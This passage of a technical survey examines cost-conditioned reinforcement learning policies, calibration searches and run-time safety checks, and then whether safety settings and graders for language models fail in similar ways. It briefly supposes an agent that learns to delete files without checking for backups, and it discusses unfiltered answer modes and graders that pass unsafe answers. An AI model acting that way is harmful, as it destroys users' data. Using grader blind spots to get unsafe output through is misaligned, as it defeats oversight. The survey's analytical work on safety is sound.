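Wachi and colleagues turn this into a method called Provably Lifetime Safe Reinforcement Learning (PLS). It leaves the trained network unchanged and searches for the best values to enter:

1. Train a CDT policy on the recordings.
2. Choose a starting setting known to keep the average cost within κ.
3. Run 20 episodes at that setting and record the average return and cost.
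4. Fit one Gaussian process to the measured returns and another to the measured costs. A Gaussian process predicts the value at every setting, with a standard deviation that is small near the measurements and grows further away.
5. Calculate a cautious upper estimate of the cost at each setting, and allow only settings where this estimate is at most κ.
6. Among the allowed settings that might reveal further safe ones, measure the most uncertain. Repeat until little uncertainty remains.
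7. Search the allowed settings for the highest return, then keep the best one for long-term use.

The upper estimate is the predicted cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. If there are |Z| possible settings and Δ is the accepted chance of failure, the multiplier for measurement number j is

√(2 ln(|Z| j² π² ÷ 6Δ)),

where π is the usual circle constant. With 1,000 settings and a 5% chance of failure, the multiplier is about 4.6 for the first measurement and 5.7 for the twentieth. The invented table below applies the first multiplier to a limit of 20.

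| Setting | Predicted cost | Standard deviation | Upper estimate | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 12.6 | yes |
| B | 13 | 1.5 | 19.8 | yes |
| C | 15 | 2 | 24.1 | no |
| D | 10 | 5 | 32.8 | no |

Setting D has a lower predicted cost than B, but the prediction is too uncertain. Measuring at a nearby allowed setting could reduce the uncertainty enough to allow D later.

The measurements describe the policy and not the limit, so an operator who changes κ can reuse them.

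### What the guarantee requires

Wachi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − Δ, every setting PLS tries, including its final choice, has an average cost of at most κ. The guarantee requires a safe starting setting, a correct Gaussian process model, and a known limit L on how fast the average cost can change with the setting.

The theorem about F supports using a Gaussian process, but it doesn't establish that the one used in the experiments is the right one. The researchers used a standard model and chose by hand how quickly it lets the cost vary. They also modelled return and cost separately, although the theorem allows the errors in the two to be related. They acknowledge that an accurate model is not always feasible and that a few unsafe trials may occur. Their plots show some unsafe trials, followed by a quick return to safe settings.

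The experiments also used L = 0. Under the rule as printed, this would allow every setting as soon as any one setting had an upper estimate within κ. The program presumably checked each setting's own upper estimate instead, which is a sensible shortcut but relies entirely on the Gaussian process.

Control engineers have had similar problems when tuning machines. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) examines SafeOpt, the family of search methods on which PLS builds. Most implementations replace the proven multiplier with a constant such as 2, which removes the guarantee. The proven versions usually need an upper bound on a measure of the unknown function's complexity, and engineers have no reliable way to obtain one. In numerical experiments, both problems led to safety violations. A very high bound does not help much, because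 the search can then get stuck near its starting point (*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, 2024).

PLS uses a proven multiplier and avoids the complexity bound by assuming that the true cost curve is a random draw from its model. An operator cannot easily check that assumption either.

Fiedler and colleagues propose relying only on a known bound on measurement noise and a known L, the most the cost can change per unit of distance between settings. Suppose a setting has a measured cost of 12, the measurement is off by at most 2, and L is 1.5. The true cost is then at most 14, so if the cost limit is 20, every setting within (20 − 14) ÷ 1.5 = 4 units is safe. Physical knowledge may supply L for a machine, but it's harder to see where L would come from for a neural network's response to a requested cost.

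Other versions try to weaken the assumptions. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the complexity bound from data and proves that the resulting search is safe with high probability. The method in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) can keep the share of unsafe trials below a chosen target even when the Gaussian process is wrong. But one experiment used a target of 30%, which would be far too high for a machine that can injure someone.

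### Results on nine tasks

PLS kept the average cost within the limit in all nine tasks at both κ = 20 and κ = 40. CDT, trained the same way but given the limit itself and the highest recorded return, exceeded the limit in three of these 18 cases.

| Task and limit | Cost, CDT | Cost, PLS | Reward, CDT | Reward, PLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Circle, 20 | 45 | 15 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Drone-Circle, 20 | 22 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
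| Ant-Run, 40 | 44 | 22 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

These networks could behave safely, but the obvious input did not make them do it. PLS also corrected excessive caution. In Hopper-Velocity with a limit of 20, it raised the average cost from about 2 to 8 and the reward from 0.68 to 0.83. Across the nine tasks at that limit, the average reward was 0.74 for PLS and 0.72 for CDT, so the extra safety did not lower the average reward.

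The comparison is uneven because PLS could run trials in the test environment and CDT could not. A simpler search with the same number of trials might also have found good settings, so the results do not show how much the Gaussian process contributed. A search with 30 measurements would need 600 episodes, which is easy in a simulator but may be slow, expensive or dangerous on a real machine.

### When no setting is safe

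The need for a safe start may be the most serious obstacle. Wachi and colleagues consider it a mild requirement, because the operator can request a low return and a low cost. In their experiments, the requested costs in the starting settings were between 0 and 5.

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, found that requesting a low cost often isn't enough to keep the actual cost within the limit. On eight navigation tasks in which a simulated robot reaches goals or presses buttons, CDT exceeded the limit of 25 at every requested cost they tried, down to a fifth of the limit. Its actual cost barely changed with the request. Across fifteen tasks, CDT stayed within the limit in five when given the limit itself, and in seven when the researchers picked the safest request for each task.

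Lowering the requested return as well might have helped. Still, an operator cannot assume that a request is safe because it looks cautious. None of the nine tasks used to test PLS were navigation tasks.

If no setting is safe, the policy itself has to change. Haroon and Fleming trained a network to score recorded episodes for safety and kept only the higher-scoring ones. They tested the selection using 200 yes-or-no labels for whether an episode had exceeded the limit. The test is designed to have at most a 10% chance of approving a selection in which more than 25% of the episodes are unsafe. Selections passed for four of the fifteen tasks. When they retrained CDT on approved selections for those four tasks, all 36 runs had an average cost within the limit. On two of the four, both navigation tasks, CDT trained on all the data had exceeded the limit by nearly 50%.

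### When the environment changes

A calibration curve applies to one policy in one environment. If a robot's tyres wear down, a request that used to give a cost of 18 may give 25. PLS keeps using the setting found by its search and has no step for detecting such a change.

*Safe-CDT*, listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, adapts CDT to an environment with different dynamics and a different limit. It estimates how often the policy can achieve a requested outcome there and adjusts the requests accordingly. The estimates use the Wilson score interval, a confidence interval for a proportion that works with few trials. For instance, 18 successes in 20 episodes give a 95% interval from about 70% to 97%. Besides recalibrating the input, Safe-CDT fine-tunes a small part of the network.

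In the main test, Safe-CDT had an average cost of 8.56 against a limit of 30, and the lowest violation rate of the methods compared. This margin leaves room for error, but it may also mean that the policy gives up reward. Safety varied across other pairs of environments, so an operator would have to test each new environment.

### Calibrating for single episodes

PLS limits only the average cost, and 20 episodes per setting can easily miss a rare disaster.

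An operator who cares about single episodes can instead count how many exceed the limit. This needs no model of how settings relate, but the test episodes must be independent and resemble later use. If all 59 test episodes stay within the limit, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of future episodes will exceed it. Reducing 5% to 1% takes 299 episodes, all within the limit. An operator who tests ten settings and then picks one needs more evidence for each, because one may pass by luck. A simple correction raises the 59 episodes to 104 per setting.

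Haroon and Fleming applied this kind of bound to policies that imitate their selected episodes. Pooled over fifteen tasks, the bound on the share of episodes over the limit was 22.4%, compared with 62.7% for policies that imitate every recorded episode. The average cost was within the limit in twelve of the fifteen tasks.

### Blocking an action instead of requesting restraint

A run-time check examines each proposed action before the machine carries it out, so it can stop a particular action, which even a well-calibrated request cannot do. Engineers often call such a check a shield. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes several kinds. Some override any action that breaks a formal rule. Others switch to a backup policy unless they can certify that the agent could recover from the proposed action.

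Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, turns a cost limit into such a check. At each step, the highest cost an action may have is

remaining allowance ÷ remaining steps.

Each step may use at most an equal share of what remains under the limit. If the proposed action would use more, the program replaces it with a safer one. This keeps the total within the limit in every episode, however badly the policy behaves. The check becomes stricter in dense or rapidly changing traffic.

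The rule can be very strict when each step costs either 0 or 1. With a limit of 10 over 200 steps, the first action may cost at most 0.05, so the program blocks any unsafe action, which would cost 1. Even if the agent incurs no cost, the program allows an unsafe action only in the last ten steps. A designer who wants to allow one earlier must divide the limit across the steps differently.

The guarantee also requires an accurate estimate of each action's cost before the agent acts, and a safe enough alternative at every step. Tomashevskiy tested the check in four simulated driving environments with varying traffic, measuring danger mainly by distance from other cars or the edge of the road. The policy was a deep Q-network, which chooses actions by their estimated return and receives no cost limit. The average collision rate fell from 8.2% to 0.7%. Some collisions remained because a low estimated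 danger score does not rule them out.

A request and a check therefore fail for different reasons. A request fails if the network has learned the wrong response to it, for example because the recordings contain lucky episodes or few examples. A check can still block the resulting action, but it fails if its model of danger is wrong or no safe action remains. In the earlier example of a robot that slides over a line, a check would help only if it could predict the slide.

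Building that model is the main difficulty. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the risk of every action from a model of a small grid world with lava, then blocks actions whose risk is above a threshold such as 0.01. Only a few violations remained during training. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that most shields assume the designer fully knows the part of the environment that matters for safety, but people often turn to recorded data because they lack such a model.

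A check learned from the same recordings as the policy is less independent. *ConBaT* (2023) adds a safety critic to a transformer policy and uses it to correct proposed actions. The critic scores each proposed action at every step, according to *BarrierFormer* (2026), which reimplements the method for comparison. But the critic and the policy share most of one network, so an error in the shared part may affect both. The Q-learning Penalized Transformer has a milder form of this problem, because the critics that can reject its cost-conditioned policy's actions learn from the same training data as the policy.

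Brahmanage and Kumar use the learned cost estimates to decide which combinations of action and remaining limit appear in training, rather than as a separate check that can veto each action. When the agent acts, the policy again receives the remaining limit as an input. The average cost stayed within the limit in all 38 DSRL tasks, which is good evidence for this kind of training, but nothing would block an unsafe action if the policy proposed one.

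No published experiment appears to combine a cost-conditioned policy with a check built independently of the policy's training data. The two could work well together, because a policy that responds properly to its cost input would propose fewer unsafe actions. Tomashevskiy proves that the loss of reward is small when the check rarely intervenes and its replacement actions are not much worse. With CDT, however, each replacement action enters the window of recent steps that the network takes as input. Frequent interventions could produce histories unlike any in the training data, so an operator would need to calibrate the policy with the check switched on.

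## Do safety settings given to language models raise the same problem?

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a token, which is a word or part of a word, and adding it to the text so far. Developers can train a model to read a safety setting, such as a marker for "safe" or a written list of permitted topics, along with the user's prompt. The model is then a conditioned policy in which the text so far is the state, the next token is the action and the setting is the requested value.

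Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, whereas the result of a robot's action can vary, since a blind bend may be empty one day and busy the next. Russo therefore treats language generation as a deterministic environment. Paster and colleagues' theorem then implies that the model will always produce an answer with the requested label if the labels are correct, the model has learned the recorded probabilities exactly, and the data contain such an answer for the prompt.

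However, the labels may be wrong. People cannot read hundreds of thousands of answers, so developers usually have another program, a grader, label them.

### What a faulty grader lets through

Suppose a grader passes every safe answer but also wrongly passes 10% of unsafe ones. If half of the training answers to a prompt are unsafe, the unsafe share of those labelled safe is

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%.

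The same grader gives very different results on other prompts.

| Unsafe share of all answers | Answers labelled safe | Unsafe share of those labelled safe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 1% |
| 50% | 55% | 9% |
| 90% | 19% | 47% |
| 99% | 11% | 91% |

A model that learned these labels perfectly and was set to "safe" would give unsafe answers at the rate in the last column. It would do worst on prompts that mostly draw unsafe answers, where the setting matters most. More data from the same source and grader would not help.

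An average over the whole dataset can hide this. Suppose half the training answers respond to harmless prompts and are all safe, while the other half respond to dangerous prompts and are 90% unsafe. Only about 8% of all answers labelled safe are then unsafe, but for dangerous prompts the proportion is 47%. Dangerous prompts also supply only 16% of the answers labelled safe, so the model has fewer examples to learn from for those prompts. Russo notes that in language generation, a model imitating successful texts meets the same states that occur in those texts. That is true for a single prompt, but across many prompts most successes come from the easy ones.

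If the grader's errors are random, it might reject the same unsafe answer on a second reading. A wrongly passed answer is like a winning gamble, because the model can copy the answer but not the grader's mistake. Developers can grade the same answer again, which gives them an advantage over engineers with recorded car trips. If three graders with independent errors each wrongly pass 10% of unsafe answers, a majority vote passes only 2.8%, and the 47% in the table falls to 20%.

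Voting does not help if all the graders make the same mistake, for example by passing harmful advice whenever it is politely worded. The model can repeat such answers, and they will pass every time. Shared mistakes also make testing unreliable. The grader that labelled a model's training data would rate the model perfectly safe even if 47% of its answers were unsafe. If the grader's errors were random, it would still catch 43 of those 47 percentage points.

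*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used several graders to audit language models and warns that the graders' absolute rates are not interchangeable. A request for "at most 1% unsafe answers" would therefore mean different things with different graders.

### Markers for good and bad text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained small models (124 million parameters) from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. They put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence, or each line of code, depending on whether its automatic score passed a threshold. When generating text, they started with the "good" marker. They tested the method on offensive language, personal information and Python code style. They compare it to the Decision Transformer.

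For offensive language, the grader's estimate of the probability that a text is toxic averaged 0.0141 over 4,096 generated texts with ordinary training and 0.0011 with markers. Markers also worked better when used from the start of training. For personal information, the misalignment score was 0.0013 with markers throughout, 0.0018 when the best method of training on the grader's scores began halfway through, and 0.0023 when it began in the last tenth.

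Discarding low-scoring documents was a strong alternative to training with markers, much as imitating only safe episodes is for robots. It gave the best scores for code style but considerably reduced the model's general ability in two of the three tasks. Training with markers lets the model learn language from bad text without later imitating it.

The results show that a marker can steer a model, but they leave some doubt about how safe the output is. Korbak and colleagues scored the output with the same graders that had labelled the training data, so the scores would not reveal any consistent errors in the grading. They also used only two markers, so the experiment could not test whether the model would produce a particular level of toxicity on request.

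### Written safety settings

*Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) replaced markers with a safety configuration, a written description of what the model may and may not produce. An authorized user supplies it when using the model. For example, a game company's configuration might allow bloody fights but not severed limbs.

They trained the model in five steps:

1. They sorted harmful content into eight categories. Each training configuration allowed some of these and forbade the rest, which gave 256 combinations. Ten templates turned these into 2,560 written configurations.
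2. They paired each training prompt with four configurations, including some that allowed what the prompt asked for and some that did not.
3. Two versions of GPT-4o, one with its safety training removed, wrote several answers to each pair.
4. Language models graded the answers. An answer received a small penalty for each allowed risk it contained, a medium one for not addressing the prompt, and a large one for each forbidden risk.
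5. The model first learned to imitate good answers, then to prefer them to answers with larger penalties. The final dataset had 122,000 pairs.

This gives the setting the meaning of a limit, which CDT's ordinary labels lack. Allowing violence in a configuration does not mean requesting it, because even an allowed risk carries a small penalty.

The second stage of training also matters because it shows the model what to avoid. After the first stage, which uses only imitation, 17.2% of answers were helpful but violated the safety configuration. The second stage, which trains the model to prefer good answers, reduced this to 5.2%.

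Zhang and colleagues measure obedience by scoring each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 1, making the score negative if the answer breaks the configuration, and averaging the results. A refusal counts as 0. A helpful answer that follows the configuration can therefore cancel out a helpful one that breaks it. The version trained only by imitation scored higher than an ordinary safety-trained model given the configuration and five examples (0.238 against 0.217), but it broke the configuration almost ten times as often (17.2% against 1.8%).

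They withheld three categories from training (weapons, drugs and sexual content) to see how the model would handle unfamiliar configurations.

| Measure | Configurations seen in training | Unseen configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience score | 0.408 | 0.293 |
| Helpful and within the configuration | 52.0% | 42.8% |
| Helpful but outside the configuration | 5.2% | 8.0% |

The model still did much better than the untrained alternatives on unseen configurations, though it violated these more often than those it saw in training. Harder test prompts may explain some of the drop in performance, because the ordinary model's score with five examples also fell, from 0.217 to 0.141. On a separate set of 200 prompts for five realistic uses, human graders found that 8% of the trained model's answers were helpful but unsafe.

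Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing unsafe answers with refusals. When the trained model checked its own answers, the share of answers on familiar configurations that were helpful but unsafe fell only from 5.2% to 3.0%. For a model without the special training, the share fell even less, from 17.9% to 16.1%. The share fell to zero when GPT-4o did the checking, but GPT-4o also graded the test, so it had already removed everything it would have counted as unsafe.

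### New rules and combinations of rules

Si, Sun and colleagues (2026) went back to simple markers in *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*. For each training prompt, they generated one constructive answer, one unfiltered answer and one refusal. They marked each kind with a different random string in the model's instructions, and the operator chooses a behaviour by inserting its string.

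This design avoids much of the trouble with recorded episodes. Every prompt has an answer in every mode, so no request is rare. The label depends on how the answer was written, not on how it turned out, so lucky results aren't selected. But an answer written in the constructive mode can still be unsafe. In later tests on several sets of risky prompts, the resulting model gave safe answers 96.7% of the time in its cautious mode and 62.4% in a more permissive one.

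*Beyond Static Alignment* (2026), a later paper by much the same team, describes a system called PACT. The operator writes a policy that sets whether the model should comply, redirect the user to something constructive, or refuse for each kind of risk. The model first outputs which risk a prompt involves, then looks up the action and follows it. On 5,361 prompts about five kinds of risk that were absent from training, PACT scored 0.557 by Zhang and colleagues' method, compared with 0.425 for the next best model. Without the explicit classification step, PACT scored only 0.234.

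PACT's advantage came entirely from prompts where the policy allowed an answer, on which it scored 0.885, against 0.541 for the next best model. On prompts where the policy called for redirection, it scored 0.228, the lowest of the five models tested. The score combines helpfulness and safety, so the low result could mean that the answers were unsafe or just unhelpful. Either way, PACT's higher average is not evidence that it is better at following restrictions.

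PACT also has a fixed policy for the most serious risks, which the operator is not supposed to be able to override. Training builds this policy into the model, so it is also learned behaviour rather than an outside check. Few prompts in Zhang and colleagues' realistic scenarios triggered the policy, and 83% of the answers to those prompts were safe.

In *MOSAIC*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several restrictions at once. For each of five topics, including alcohol and betting, they trained a few artificial tokens that make an existing model refuse requests about that topic. When training included combinations of topics, an 8-billion-parameter model refused at least 99.8% of requests about blocked topics, with up to four blocked at once, and wrongly refused fewer than 5% of other requests.

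Tokens trained one topic at a time did not work together. The paper reports around 50% for two topics and 33% for three, which would fit a model that obeyed only one restriction at a time. CDT has a similar difficulty when the recordings contain the requested return and the requested cost but never together. When ordinary written instructions listed the forbidden topics, correct refusals also fell as the list grew, from 76.7% for one topic to 44.5% for four.

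More capable general models follow written rules better, but not perfectly. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) reports tests of two 2026 models, both since succeeded by newer ones. GPT-5.4 scored 96.8% on safety rules and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.7%. On a measure that combines safety with other required behaviour, they scored 85.3% and 72.1%.

Unfamiliar rules are hard for graders too. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested models that judge text against a written policy. The models had trouble applying a new framework of rules even after the experimenters organized the relevant parts of the policy for them. Training labels for a new kind of setting may therefore contain more errors than labels for a familiar one. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) proposes a grader that reads the setting and scores how serious a violation is, for developers to use directly in reinforcement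 learning. This resembles adding a cost critic to CDT, and it would also depend on the accuracy of the scores.

### Luck in conversations and tool use

Chance affects the transitions in a conversation, but not those within a single answer, because the model cannot control or fully predict the user's next message. Suppose a user asks an assistant about the dose of a painkiller. The assistant can answer immediately, which is safe for 95% of users but dangerous for the 5% who take another medicine, or it can first ask about other medicines, which is always safe. In the recorded conversations it did each half the time, so 2.5% of the conversations ended with a dangerous answer.

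If developers label each conversation by how it ended, a model set to "safe" answers immediately in 0.475 ÷ 0.975, or about 49%, of conversations. The setting lowers the danger only from 2.5% to 2.4%. If the operator requests conversations that are both safe and finished in one reply, only an immediate answer can qualify, so the model always answers immediately and the danger doubles to 5%. As with the robot's two routes, a more demanding request produces a riskier policy.

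Tool use introduces the same kind of luck. An agent that deletes files without checking for a backup may cause no harm in most recorded tasks, and training on those tasks would teach it that checking is unnecessary. A grader that judged the decision as well as the result could avoid this, but it would have to recognize the danger in a task that ended well.

*SeDT* (Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues, 2026) applies return-to-go to conversations, but for a different purpose. The method scores each earlier message by its relevance to the final task, labels it with the sum of its own score and those of all later messages, and shows these labels to the model before it answers. This raised GPT-4o-mini's average score on three kinds of task from 53.3 to 68.7. On 25 maths problems, random relevance scores gave 60.8 and the calculated ones 68.0, so the relevance scores carry useful information. The researchers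 did not train the model to use the labels. Nobody requests a level of safety or quality either, so the experiment does not test whether a model can deliver a requested outcome.

Setti and colleagues also cite a large study in which models received a task piece by piece instead of all at once. The gap between a model's better and worse attempts at the same task more than doubled. A safety setting that works on single prompts may therefore need separate tests in conversations.

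### Which findings carry over

The evidence from robots and simulated cars applies to language models to varying degrees.

| Finding from control tasks | Support for language models |
|---|---|
| The input can steer behaviour | Experiments with markers, strings and written settings |
| Unfamiliar settings are less reliable | Experiment, though the test prompts may also have been harder |
| Settings learned separately can fail in combination | Experiment with learned tokens |
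| Exact imitation of successes cannot make them rarer | Argument, from Russo's theorem; success here means the grader's label |
| Outcome labels reward lucky choices | Argument, for noisy graders, conversations and tools |
| A more demanding request can increase harm | Argument only |
| The delivered level can differ from the requested one | Untested for numerical safety levels |
| Trial runs can correct the requested value | Untested |

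No published experiment appears to have set a language model to several numerical safety levels and compared each with the model's rate of unsafe answers. Existing settings mostly name permitted topics or choose among a few modes, so they have no equivalent of a cost limit of 10. A fair test would need a grader that was not used in training, and conversations in which the same choice by the model can end well or badly.
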